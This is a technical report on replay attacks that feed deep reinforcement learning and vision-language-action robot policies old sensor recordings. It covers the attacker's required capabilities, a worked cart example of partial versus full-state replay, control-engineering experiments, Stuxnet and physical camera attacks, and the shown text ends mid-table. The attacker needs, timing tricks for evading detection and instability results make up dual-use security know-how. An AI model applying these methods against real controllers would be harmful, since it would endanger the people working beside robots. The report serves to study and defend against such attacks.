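# Replay attacks on the observations of deep reinforcement learning agents

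## Trained policies, their sensors and what a replay attack is

A replay attack on a reinforcement learning agent replaces the data its sensors are producing now with genuine data that sensors produced earlier. The attack leaves the agent's software unchanged, but the software chooses actions based on its input, so an attacker who controls the input has some control over the actions. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, using a numerical score as feedback. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the software learns. Engineers use it to build controllers for robot arms, mobile robots and humanoids, where a wrong action can hurt someone.

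### The control loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes the setting as a loop between an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later, the environment returns a numerical reward, $R_{t+1}$, and a new state, $S_{t+1}$. The distribution $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of next state $s'$ and reward $r$, given state $s$ and action $a$. This probability depends only on the current state and action, which makes the loop a Markov decision process (MDP). The chapter treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

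The policy is the function that turns what the agent receives into an action. For a pick-and-place robot arm, in the chapter's example, the actions might be motor voltages and the states the latest readings of joint angles and velocities, with a reward of +1 for each object placed and a small penalty for jerky motion. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) gives the objective for a robot with a camera as

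$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the neural network, $T$ for the length of the episode and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for the discount on later rewards.

The textbook counts a robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. The camera, its cable and the driver that delivers its frames therefore lie outside the agent, and the policy has no other way to observe the world. An attacker who takes over these components has not tampered with the agent as the textbook defines it.

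### Observations and short histories

Few robots receive the full state of their surroundings. The usual formalism for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) defines as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O)$. $S$, $A$, $P$ and $R$ are the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O$ is the distribution that generates an observation from the hidden state, $o \sim O(s)$. The agent receives only $o$. On a robot, the observation usually has several parts. In *One Phase Is Enough*, it is a pair $o_t = (I_t, p_t)$ of camera images and proprioception, meaning the robot's measurements of its own body, such as joint positions and velocities. Each path by which observation data reach the policy is an observation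 channel.

The policy's performance depends on how well $o$ reflects $s$. Hausknecht and Stone, writing about incomplete and noisy sensing, point out that Q-values (estimates of the long-term return from taking a given action) can be arbitrarily wrong when a network computes them from an observation that doesn't reflect the underlying state. A replay attack deliberately causes the same mismatch by supplying an observation from an earlier state while the system is in $s_t$.

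A single image is also a poor observation because it doesn't show velocity. One screen of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is travelling, so two different states produce the same picture. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) stacked the last four frames into one input of 84 × 84 × 4 pixels, so that motion appears as a difference between frames. Hausknecht and Stone instead gave their network one frame at a time and added a recurrent layer, which keeps a memory from step to step. On nine standard Atari games, it did roughly as well, on average, as the stacked version. Current robots also use several recent steps as input. In *Blind Dexterity* (2026), a humanoid handles objects without cameras, and its object-handling policies take in the last five steps of proprioception and actions, a window of 0.1 seconds.

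These histories affect what a false stream does to the policy. If an attacker repeats one old image, a four-frame stack holds four identical frames within a few steps, as it would if the scene were motionless. If the attacker plays a moving recording instead, the stack also yields velocities that are consistent with one another but out of date. The switch is visible in the stack only while it contains both live and recorded frames, which lasts three steps with four frames. A recurrent memory can retain information from the live period for longer.

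### What freezing the policy means

Developers commonly train a robot policy in simulation, then fix its weights and copy it to the machine. In *Embedded Sim-to-Real Visual Servoing* (2026), for example, two reaching policies each trained for 10 million simulated steps and then ran on a real arm with no further adjustment. Each policy takes 15 numbers: seven joint positions, three coordinates for the end of the arm, three for the target, one indicator of the object's class and one orientation term. It returns seven small joint movements. Such a policy moves the arm toward whatever point the three target coordinates specify and cannot check where those coordinates came from.

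Reward plays no part once the policy is deployed. In *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026), an auxiliary network called the critic uses privileged information from the simulator during training to estimate future reward. The policy never receives that information, and only the policy and the frozen encoder that prepares its inputs run on the robot. If false observations make the task fail, the frozen policy does not detect the failure or learn from it, and its behaviour can change only through the observations it receives.

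### From network replay to sensor replay

The term "replay attack" comes from network security. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as repeating a valid transmission with malicious or fraudulent intent. The attacker may be the original sender or an outsider who has captured the data. The definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, are narrower and concern captured login or access-control messages. Lecture notes from the U.S. Naval Academy also count delaying valid data as a replay attack. In their example, which is the closest to attacks on an agent's observations, guards watch a secured door on a monitor, and an intruder plays them earlier footage of the door with nobody near it.

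According to the Naval Academy, the vulnerability is that the receiver cannot tell fresh data from stale. The attacker therefore does not need to understand the recording's content or even its format. Encryption alone does not help, because a recorded message still decrypts correctly when replayed. It helps to make each message differ from the last in a way the receiver can check, for example with a clock in view of the camera, a sequence number, or a random challenge that the sender has to answer.

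A replay attack does not require an open network. MITRE's *Replay* entry, which concerns spacecraft, includes attacks that re-send captured traffic over a vehicle's internal buses, the lines that connect its components. According to the entry, the attacker has to match the time tags and counters that the receiving system accepts. A robot's sensors also send data to its computer over internal lines, so the definition applies to robots with little change. Here the valid transmission is a stretch of real camera frames or joint readings, and the receiver is the policy.

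*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay attack on a learned controller. The controller moves a simulated UR5, an industrial robot arm, towards a target while avoiding a moving human arm. It computes each command $u_t = F(x_t, x_t^{\text{prop}})$ from the current image $x_t$ and proprioception $x_t^{\text{prop}}$. The attacker first records a long stretch of normal operation without interfering, and later replaces the live images with the recorded images $x'_t$. The controller then issues commands that suit the recording, and the robot arm carries them out. The attacker must be able to read and replace the camera stream, but does not need to know $F$.

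Sensor replay differs from network replay in two ways. A stolen password has to work only once, in a single message, whereas a replayed sensor stream has to keep working for as long as the attack lasts, while the robot's true position drifts away from the recorded one. The second difference is that a policy acts on the recording, so the same data both cause the deviation and conceal it. Footage replayed to security guards only hides an intruder, because the guards do not operate the door. Similarly, the Stuxnet malware showed recorded normal readings to the operators of Iranian centrifuges while it damaged the machines by other means.

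### Other kinds of false observation

Replay is one of several ways to give a policy false data. The table shows how each would affect the UR5 at the same moment, as a person's forearm moves into the robot's path.

| Kind | Where the false data come from | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | The true current image plus a small computed change | The forearm is in the picture, under faint noise that the attacker has tuned to alter the chosen action |
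| Delayed | The true stream, late | The forearm appears half a second after it really arrived |
| Frozen | One old image, repeated | The workspace stays clear and the robot appears to stand still |
| Replayed | A sequence recorded earlier | The robot makes a complete earlier reach across a clear workspace |
| Fabricated | Images the attacker computes, never recorded | A rendered robot moves as the real one has been commanded to, with no forearm in the scene |

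Among attacks on observations, perturbations have been studied the longest. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested them on four Atari games and three training algorithms, and found that a perturbation designed against one policy also interferes with another policy trained for the same task. The attacker normally works within a perturbation budget, a cap on how far the altered observation may lie from the true one, and often needs detailed knowledge of the network. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), for example, assumes an attacker who intercepts observations on their way to a trained agent and has full access to its policy network. In a replay attack, by contrast, the substituted image may be nothing like the true one, and the attacker need not know anything about the network. Every replayed frame originally came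 from the sensor and shows no sign of tampering when examined alone.

Delayed and frozen observations are closer to a replay attack. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) imposes both on a single robot policy, along with a pattern overlaid on the camera images. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which maps images and an instruction to actions and usually learns by imitation, so it is not strictly a reinforcement learning agent, but the same categories apply. The paper treats a limited delay as recoverable, because the late images are still somewhat related to the robot's current position. Once the monitor confirms that a frame is repeating, the system stops trying to recover and suppresses the robot's motion. The image alone is not enough to identify a freeze, since a nearly static picture may also mean that the robot has legitimately paused.

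Yu and colleagues use "replay" to mean repeating a single frame. A moving recording, by contrast, contains the kind of motion that a check for a stuck camera looks for. Because it was made beforehand, it never shows the effects of the robot's present actions, which a delayed stream eventually does. An attacker can fabricate a stream that includes these effects by computing each image from the robot's commands, but this requires a working model of the robot and the scene, while replay requires only storage. These categories overlap slightly, since a delay that grows by one second every second produces a frozen frame.

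### Experience replay and poisoned training data

Experience replay, despite its similar name, is a training technique that involves no attacker and is unrelated to replay attacks. Mnih and colleagues stored each step of play as a record $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, kept the most recent million frames, and updated the network on random samples from that store. Consecutive frames of a game are very similar, and random sampling breaks up this correlation. It also lets each experience contribute to many updates. The store is no longer used once the policy is frozen. Textbooks still cover the method, as Bista (2026) does in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* under the heading "learning from remembered transitions".

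Poisoning is tampering with that store, or with anything else that feeds the training process, and it damages the policy's weights. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), the attacker inserts a visual trigger into a small fraction of a mobile robot's training images but leaves its laser-ranging data unchanged. The aim is a policy that behaves normally until the trigger appears. A replay attack, as defined in this report, doesn't change the weights and needs no access to training.

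Whether a falsified sensor signal corrupts a policy's training or deceives a trained policy can depend only on when the attack happens. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, list the environment, sensors, reward signal, experience memory and actuators as points where an attacker can reach a deep reinforcement learning agent. In one of their examples, a self-driving vehicle's reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by satellite positioning. An attacker who falsifies the position signal during training corrupts the reward, and the vehicle learns to navigate wrongly. After training, the same falsification gives a sound policy a false observation if position is among its inputs.

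### Kinds of evidence

Recorded incidents and hardware demonstrations provide evidence about whether attackers can get false data into real sensors, but the data often goes to a human operator or a conventional controller. Control theory addresses when a monitor can detect a replay. As Parameshwaran and colleagues note, its results generally assume known equations of motion and a handful of measurements, and a neural network that works from images meets neither assumption. There are many controlled experiments on learned policies, but most of them test perturbations. Behzadan and Munir wrote in 2018 that there was still very little work on run-time attacks other than adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to mislead a network. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, still ranks perturbed observations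 among the most extensively studied attacks. The scarcest evidence comes from tests in which someone records a policy's own observations and plays them back to it, and most of these tests date from 2026.

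## Replaying one channel and replaying the whole state

A robot's policy usually takes in several kinds of data, and an attacker who reaches one of them may not reach the rest. In the UR5 study, Parameshwaran and colleagues let the attacker replace the camera images but treat proprioception as trusted, so the controller combines an old image with the arm's true joint readings. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* similarly divides a mobile robot's observation into camera images and other sensors, such as laser ranging, because an attacker cannot control all parts of it equally well. An attacker with fewer channels does not always do less damage to a system under feedback control.

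### The attack in symbols

Number the observation channels from 1 to $m$, and write $o_t^i$ for what channel $i$ delivers at step $t$. The attacker first records a run, $o'_1, \dots, o'_n$, then picks a set $S$ of channels and a starting step $t_a$. For the next $n$ steps the policy receives

$$\tilde o_t^{\,i}=\begin{cases} o'^{\,i}_{t-t_a+1} & \text{if } i\in S,\\[2pt] o_t^{\,i} & \text{if } i\notin S.\end{cases}$$

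The agent computes its action from this mixture, $a_t=\pi(\tilde o_t)$, while the environment transitions from its true state $s_t$. If $S$ contains every channel, the attack is a full-state replay. If at least one channel stays live, this report calls it a single-channel replay, even when several channels are replayed. If the recorded frames are all identical, the attack is a freeze. The formula does not include a perturbation budget.

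Control engineers use matrices to specify which channels are attacked. In *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems*, Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018) write the readings that reach the controller as $\tilde y(k)=\Lambda_y y(k)+\Gamma_y a_s(k)$. $\Lambda_y$ has a 0 on its diagonal for each attacked sensor and a 1 for each of the others, so it removes the attacked readings. $\Gamma_y$ puts the recorded values $a_s(k)$ in their place.

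*Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (Eslami, Yu and Pirani, 2026) uses a simpler notation, in which the replayed reading of sensor $i$ is $y_i^*(t)=y_i(t-\tau)$. The same formula describes a delay of $\tau$. If the recording ends just as the attack begins, the two attacks deliver the same readings for the first $\tau$ seconds. After that, the delayed stream continues, but the recording has run out, and the attacker has to stop or start it again.

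### What the attacker needs

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attacks along three axes: knowledge of the system, access to read its data, and the ability to disrupt it. Replay requires no knowledge of the system. For a learned policy, it helps to divide the axes further, because an attacker may know how a robot moves without knowing what its network computes.

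| Capability | Does replay need it? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Yes, on every channel to be replayed, before the attack | Reading during the attack as well shows how far the live system has strayed |
| Writing | Yes, on the same channels, which includes keeping the live data out | Fewer live channels are left to contradict the recording |
| Timing | Only a choice of when to start and stop | A start at which the recording resembles the present |
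| Knowledge of the policy | No | A choice of recordings that provoke harmful actions |
| Knowledge of the dynamics | No | Fabricated data that respond to the robot's actions |
| Control of the actuators | No, if the policy's own actions do the harm | A physical disturbance of the attacker's choosing |

In the model of Teixeira and colleagues, the attacker can replay only the channels it has recorded, so it must be able to both read and write on them. Once the replay starts, it records no more data and no longer needs to read the channels.

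Some perturbation attacks, like pure replay, do not need the policy's weights, but they require more computation instead. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has only prerecorded safe demonstrations of the task, which need not come from the victim. The attacker uses them to train a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraint, then at every control step reads the current observation and searches for a harmful change within a fixed budget. A replay attacker could start from similar recordings and would need neither the training nor the search.

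The attacker needs a model of the system's dynamics only if the false data must respond to the agent's actions. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attacker who eavesdrops on a reinforcement learning agent to estimate how states follow from actions, then feeds it invented states that fit the estimate. The agent sees these states respond to its actions, while the real system receives commands chosen for the invented states.

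Several papers on replay discuss timing at length. In Eslami and colleagues' work, the attacker records only while the readings are nearly constant. In *DynaMark* (2025), which concerns machine-tool controllers, the attacker picks a segment from the same operating regime as the present one. For systems whose motion repeats, Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, point out that the attacker can wait to start the replay until the current readings match the beginning of the recording. These choices help conceal the attack, but they can also weaken it at first, because a recording that matches the present leads the controller to do roughly what it would have done anyway.

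That may be why the control literature often gives the attacker access to the actuators as well. The attackers in *DynaMark* and in Chen and colleagues' paper both alter the commands on their way to the machine. Teixeira and colleagues even say that the impact of a replay depends only on the accompanying physical attack. This is reasonable in their setting, where a plant (the physical system under control) stays at a constant operating point. It does not hold for a robot arm such as the UR5 working next to a person, where replaying a recording with no person in it changes the commands without the attacker tampering with the motors.

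Replay can also target commands. *On the performance analysis of resilient networked control systems under replay attacks* (2013) studies an attacker who erases messages from the operator to the actuator and keeps resending one stored message. Replaying observations has the same result if the policy has no memory or randomness, because replaying everything it saw on an earlier run makes it issue the commands of that run again. For such a policy, resending one stored command corresponds to freezing the whole observation.

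### Writing to the camera and writing to the frame stack

When a policy uses a stack of recent frames, an attacker can alter either the incoming observation or the agent's internal state. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) makes this distinction and emphasizes access to observations over access to the internal state. In its notation, the policy's input is $s_t=f(o_t,o_{1:t-1})$, where $f$ builds the four-frame stack for an Atari agent. An attacker on the camera line can change only $o_t$, because changing the three older frames requires writing to the agent's memory.

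Suppose a ball moves two pixels to the right in each frame, and the attacker freezes the camera when the ball is at pixel 16. The positions in the stack then change as follows.

| Frames since the freeze | True position | Positions in the stack, oldest first | Average motion per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 18 | 12, 14, 16, 16 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 20 | 14, 16, 16, 16 | 0.67 |
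| 3 | 22 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 0 |

The ball appears to slow down and stop within three frames, while the real ball keeps moving at full speed. The last column shows only one way to read motion from a stack. To a network that relies on the two newest frames, the ball would appear to stop immediately. If the attacker instead freezes an older frame, with the ball at pixel 40, the stack first holds 12, 14, 16 and 40, so the ball appears to jump suddenly, and the stack takes four frames to become uniform.

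An attacker with access to the stack could hold it at 10, 12, 14, 16. At every step, the policy would then receive observations of a ball at pixel 16 moving right at two pixels a frame. Both attackers freeze the same moment, but only this one preserves the ball's velocity.

A single channel can also carry more than one variable. The agent gets both position and velocity from the images in the stack, so an attacker who controls the camera controls both. On other machines, they arrive separately, for example from a position estimate and a speed sensor, so an attacker can falsify one without the other.

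### A worked example

The following example is an illustration made up for this report, with a linear rule standing in for the neural network. A cart runs on a frictionless rail. Its position $p$ and velocity $v$ change at each step according to

$$p^+=p+v,\qquad v^+=v+u,\qquad u=-0.2\,p-0.8\,v,$$

where $u$ is the push that the policy chooses. The policy tries to bring the cart to rest at $p=0$. The position term pulls it back towards the target, and the velocity term brakes it. With live data on both channels this works well, and deviations shrink to about 63% of their size at each step, on average.

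The attacker has a recording of an earlier run under the same policy, with positions $p'$, velocities $v'$ and pushes $u'$. Let $e=(e_p,e_v)$ be the live state minus the recorded one. Subtracting the recorded run from the live run gives

$$e_p^+=e_p+e_v,\qquad e_v^+=e_v+(u-u').$$

The outcome now depends on $u-u'$, the part of the push that responds to the difference between the two runs. Suppose the attack begins with $e=(0,1)$, so the live cart is at the recorded cart's position but moving one unit per step faster.

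In a full-state replay, the policy receives $p'$ and $v'$ and outputs exactly $u'$. The feedback cancels, so the velocity error stays at 1 and the position error grows by 1 at every step.

If the attacker replays position alone, the policy chooses $u=-0.2\,p'-0.8\,v$, so $u-u'=-0.8\,e_v$. The policy still corrects velocity, and the velocity error falls to a fifth of its size at each step. The position error grows from 1 to 1.2, then 1.24, and settles at 1.25. The cart stops drifting, but the policy can't correct the remaining position error because it never receives the live position.

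If the attacker replays velocity alone, $u-u'=-0.2\,e_p$. The policy still pulls the cart towards the target, but its braking now depends on the recorded velocity instead of the live one. The error equations have the characteristic equation $\lambda^2-2\lambda+1.2=0$, with roots $1\pm0.447i$. Their absolute value is $\sqrt{1.2}\approx1.095$, so the cart swings back and forth with an amplitude that grows by a factor of about 1.095 per step. The swings grow because the policy acts only once per step, on a position that is already changing. In continuous time, an undamped spring would swing at constant amplitude.

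| Step | Position error, both channels replayed | Position error, position replayed | Position error, velocity replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.25 | −6.3 |
| 19 | 19 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 27 | 27 | 1.25 | −24.5 |
| 34 | 34 | 1.25 | 49.0 |

The steps in the table are those at which the velocity-only error peaks. This error first exceeds the full-state error at step 32 and is clearly larger by step 34. Replaying both channels therefore moves the cart further from where it should be in a short attack, while replaying velocity alone does so in a long one. If the danger lies in the speed of a collision, velocity-only replay becomes the more dangerous attack much sooner, because its velocity error exceeds 1.4 by step 6, compared with a constant 1 under full-state replay.

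So replaying fewer channels is not always milder, and the number of channels is a poor guide to the harm. The general linear case shows why. For a plant $x^+=Ax+Bu$ with the policy $u=Kx$, the error follows

$$e^+=(A+BK_L)\,e,$$

where $K_L$ is $K$ with the columns of the replayed channels set to zero. With no replay this is $A+BK$, which the designer has made stable. With full-state replay it is $A$, the plant left to itself. Every partial replay gives yet another matrix, and its stability does not follow from that of the other two. What matters is which channel stabilises the system. In the example it is velocity, and taking that channel away leaves a policy that still pushes, on live data, at the wrong moments.

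Friction makes the contrast sharper. If the cart loses a tenth of its velocity at each step, the position error under full-state replay levels off at 10, because the cart's velocity converges to the recorded velocity. Under velocity-only replay, the swings still grow without bound, by a factor of about 1.049 per step.

The starting error also matters. If $e=(0,0)$ and nothing disturbs the cart, full-state replay makes it repeat the recorded run exactly, which is harmless unless the surroundings have changed. But real machines are always subject to some disturbance. If a constant push adds 0.01 to the frictionless cart's velocity at every step, the live policy holds the resulting position error at 0.05. With the same push, the error after 100 steps is about 1.2 under position-only replay and 49.5 under full-state replay.

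Some channels carry no feedback. If an attacker replayed only the target coordinates of the reaching policies in the previous section, the arm would still control its own motion and would move smoothly and accurately to where the target used to be. The motion would be stable, so a stability calculation would not reveal the error.

### Partial replay on tanks, a chemical process and a car

Experiments in control engineering show that the choice of channel matters, but they do not isolate the effect as the cart does, since nearly all of them combine replay with some other interference. Teixeira and colleagues ran a replay on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks with two level sensors, controlled over a wireless network. The attacker wanted to steal water from tank 4, one of the upper tanks, which drains into tank 2. The attacker began replaying old data from sensor 2 at about 90 seconds,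 opened the tap on tank 4 at 100 seconds and closed it at 180, by which time the tank was empty. The replay continued until about 280 seconds, when the levels had recovered, and raised no alarm.

Replaying one channel was enough here because the theft affected only that channel. The attacker needed some knowledge of how the tanks connect to choose the channel, but not to replay it. Teixeira and colleagues note that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors may need such knowledge to stay hidden, since the uncompromised sensors can otherwise reveal the disturbance.

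Milošević and colleagues calculated the impact of different attacks on a model of a chemical process in which the controller must maintain the temperature of a tank. They compared two weak points in its network. The first exposed the tank's volume and temperature sensors, a pump and the heater. The second exposed another tank's volume sensor, a pump and a valve. They measured impact as the probability that the temperature leaves its safe range while the attack stays hard to detect. Replay had more impact at the first weak point, where it matched false data computed with full knowledge of the model, whereas blocking the signals had more impact at the second.

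This ranking does not show whether the number of channels or their identity mattered, because the more dangerous weak point exposed both more sensors and the critical one. The replay was also combined with blocked actuators. Another of their results fits the cart better. When they varied the length of the attack from 2 to 50 steps at the second weak point, the impact of most attacks soon levelled off, and only the impact of replay kept rising.

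Eslami and colleagues simulated a hatchback steering in a sinusoidal pattern. They recorded ten seconds of its motion sensor readings and replayed them while adding a constant offset to the steering. The controller received normal readings as the car's true motion departed from them. They give two different answers on whether replay alone would have been enough. They say the attacker needs the actuators to alter the physical behaviour, but also that small mismatches between replayed and true readings can build up into lane departures. The cart example suggests that both can be right, depending on the starting error, the disturbances and how long the attack lasts. The simulation can't show whether replay alone would have been enough, because it always included the steering offset.

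### Nonlinear policies

The cancellation under full-state replay does not depend on the policy being linear. Any deterministic policy without memory gives the same output for the same input, so if the recording came from that policy, $\pi(o'_t)$ is the recorded action. A stochastic policy repeats only the distribution of its actions. If the recording came from another policy or a human operator, the commands will differ from the recorded ones. In all of these cases, the commands do not depend on the live state. *Replay Attack Detection Based on Parity Space Method for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) uses the standard engineering description that replacing the sensor data opens the control loop.

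An attacker with a library of recordings could therefore choose among sequences of commands without knowing anything about the agent's network. This gives only crude control over the plant, because its response also depends on its starting state and any disturbances.

The effect of replaying a single channel is much harder to predict. For the cart, the response to a mixture of old and new data was a fixed multiple of the live error. For a network, it is $\pi(o'^{S},o^{L})-\pi(o'^{S},o'^{L})$, where $L$ denotes the live channels, and this difference can vary in size and even sign from one recorded frame to the next. A linear calculation around a single operating point is, at best, accurate only near that point. Training may also never have produced the mixture. An image showing the gripper on the left and joint readings placing it on the right can each be genuine, but no real robot could match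 both at once.

The delayed and frozen images that Yu and colleagues impose on their vision-language-action policy both produce mixtures of this kind, because proprioception stays current. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tests such a policy under camera faults rather than attacks. When the camera that views the scene froze, the policy completed none of its simulated manipulation tasks, even though its other channels stayed live. The researchers then trained it for 4,000 more updates, and in a tenth of the samples tried to replace one camera's image with an older one. Success with the frozen camera rose only to 7.3%, although the policy still completed 98.7% of tasks with its cameras working. These figures do not show whether the arm became unstable or could not find the objects.

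Actuator limits would also keep the cart's swings from growing at a constant rate indefinitely, because the pushes would reach the motor's maximum. Eslami and colleagues find that such limits do little to expose a replay, since the recorded readings stay the same whatever the actuators do. They add that a car's tyres often lose grip before the steering reaches its limit, after which a linear model no longer describes the vehicle.

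### Recurrent policies

A policy with memory does not necessarily repeat its recorded actions during a replay, because its history before the replay differs from its history before the recording. In a recurrent layer, the effect of this difference may persist, or it may fade at a rate that depends on the network.

The closest theory is that of Chen and colleagues, whose controller acts on a running estimate $\hat x$ of the plant's state. They assume that the estimator is incrementally stable, which means, roughly, that two copies given the same inputs converge even if they start from different states. The attacker records from time 0 to $T$ and replays the recording from $T$ to $2T$. During the replay, the estimate converges to the path it followed during the recording, starting from a gap of $\|\hat x(T)-\hat x(0)\|$. Once the gap has closed, the controller behaves as it did during the recording,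 and its actions no longer depend on live feedback, as with a policy without memory under replay.

Chen and colleagues prove this for an estimator built from a model of the plant. Whether a trained recurrent network behaves the same way has to be tested. If its memory lost half its old content at each step, less than a thousandth of the initial difference would remain after ten steps. But a network that has learned to retain a fact for a long time, such as the position of an obstacle it has passed, could still hold live information well into the replay. That information might help it avoid the obstacle, or it might mislead the network when combined with images that show the robot somewhere else.

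Chen and colleagues also consider an estimate that diverges from the recorded path instead of converging to it. A replay would then be easier to notice, but they warn that it could make the whole system unstable without any other attack.

Some policies, like the humanoid's in the previous section, also take their own past actions as input. An attacker on the sensor lines doesn't replace these actions, because the agent supplies them itself. They record what the policy did but not what happened as a result, so they do not restore feedback from the world.

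### Plants that are unstable when left alone

Under full-state replay, the error follows the plant's own dynamics, so the outcome depends on how the plant behaves without feedback. The chemical process of Milošević and colleagues settles without feedback, with its slowest-decaying deviation shrinking by 3% at each step. If an attacker replayed all its sensors and did nothing else, the live process would drift towards the recorded one. The frictionless cart is a borderline case because an error in velocity stays constant, which makes the error in position keep growing.

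A machine that has to balance is unstable without feedback. If its uncorrected deviations grow by 10% per step, a mismatch of 0.01 between the live and recorded states exceeds 1 after 49 steps. A mismatch ten times smaller delays this by only about 24 steps. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (2026) makes the same point about replayed control signals: they are authentic, but the system runs in open loop while they last and can become unstable. An attacker who replays observations needs no control of the actuators and no knowledge of the plant, because ordinary noise supplies the initial error.

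The effect of a replay also depends on how much live data it cuts off. Teixeira and colleagues tested an attack that blocked each sensor packet on the tank rig with probability 0.9, with the controller reusing the last value it had received. This caused a series of brief freezes, and the tank levels hardly changed. A theorem they cite guarantees stability for any loss probability below 1, provided that the system without sensor feedback is marginally stable, meaning that its deviations do not grow. It does not cover a probability of exactly 1, which is a permanent freeze. On the rig, one packet in ten was enough to keep the feedback loop closed, whereas a full-state replay lets no live packets through.

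Stability also depends on which variables are included. The hatchback that Eslami and colleagues simulated is stable in the two variables of their model, sideways velocity and yaw rate (the speed at which the car turns), so errors in these shrink over time. But the car's heading is the accumulated yaw rate, and the car's physics does not correct errors in it. A brief disturbance during a full-state replay could leave the car pointing a degree or two off its lane with a normal yaw rate, and it would continue in that direction until it left the road or the replay ended.

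## Recorded incidents and attacks on real sensors

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, recorded real sensor data and played it back to a control system that had no learned component. Researchers have also attacked learned policies on physical robots, but the main study of physical sensor attacks on such policies used distorted or invented signals, not recordings.

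### Stuxnet

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks within Stuxnet, only the earlier of which replayed sensor data. That attack targeted the Cascade Protection System, which isolates failing centrifuges and relieves excess gas pressure. The system ran on Siemens S7-417 industrial controllers, each responsible for up to 984 centrifuges. The malicious code sat on the controller, between the legitimate program and the electrical inputs and outputs. It recorded the incoming sensor values for 21 seconds, then fed them to the legitimate program in a loop. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not leave.

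*Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis from the security company Symantec by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, likewise describes 21 snapshots, one second apart. They found that the code could wait about two hours for the pressure to rise, long enough for the loop of snapshots to repeat some 340 times.

The legitimate program kept running on the false inputs that Stuxnet replayed. The operators' screens and the software alarms got their values from the same controller, so they also showed a normal plant. But the malware had cut the legitimate program off from the valves, so the program's outputs had no effect. The recording therefore only hid the attack, and Stuxnet gives no evidence about how a controller behaves when its replayed inputs still affect the machine.

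Replay did not cover all the relevant sensors. Each enrichment stage had a separate pressure controller, which opened an exhaust valve when its own sensor read too high. Langner believes, but is not certain, that the malware changed the calibration of these sensors so that any pressure counted as normal.

The readings in a loop can also jump where the recording restarts. The jump is hard to notice when readings barely change. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code waited for the plant to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days, and checked that certain valves had not moved for 300 snapshots. On a robot arm in the middle of a task, the same loop would make the arm appear to jump back every 21 seconds, unless the recording began and ended in the same pose.

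The later and better-known attack changed the speed of the centrifuges from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 in one run and 120 in the next. Langner complains that almost every publication on Stuxnet wrongly attributes the replay to this attack. Here the malware suspended the legitimate program, on a different controller, for up to an hour. The suspended program no longer updated the stored speeds, so any display that read them would have shown the values from just before the attack. Such a frozen observation would have looked normal because rotor speed is constant in normal operation. Langner adds that staff in the hall could have heard the centrifuges slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

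Nobody outside the plant knows whether the replay attack did any damage. McDonald and colleagues call its success unclear. Langner's company, The Langner Group, disagrees with Symantec about what some of the valves do, which affects the account of the physical damage but not of the replay.

### Physical signals against learned policies

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes attacks on four vision-language-action policies through their cameras and microphones. The policies were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the attacker knew nothing about their networks.

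None of the eight attacks was a replay. Six targeted the camera: one blinded it with a laser, one projected false imagery, two added coloured stripes (one with a laser, the other with electromagnetic interference), one used interference to cut frames and join them wrongly, and one used ultrasound to make the image stabiliser blur the picture. The other two targeted the microphone, one by drowning out the spoken instruction and the other by adding a false one.

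The researchers reproduced the effect of each attack in a simulator and tuned its strength there. They then attacked a real Franka Panda arm. The arm had two cameras and a microphone, and its task was to pick up and place a block. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

| Attack on the real arm | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
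| Laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light projection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes from interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
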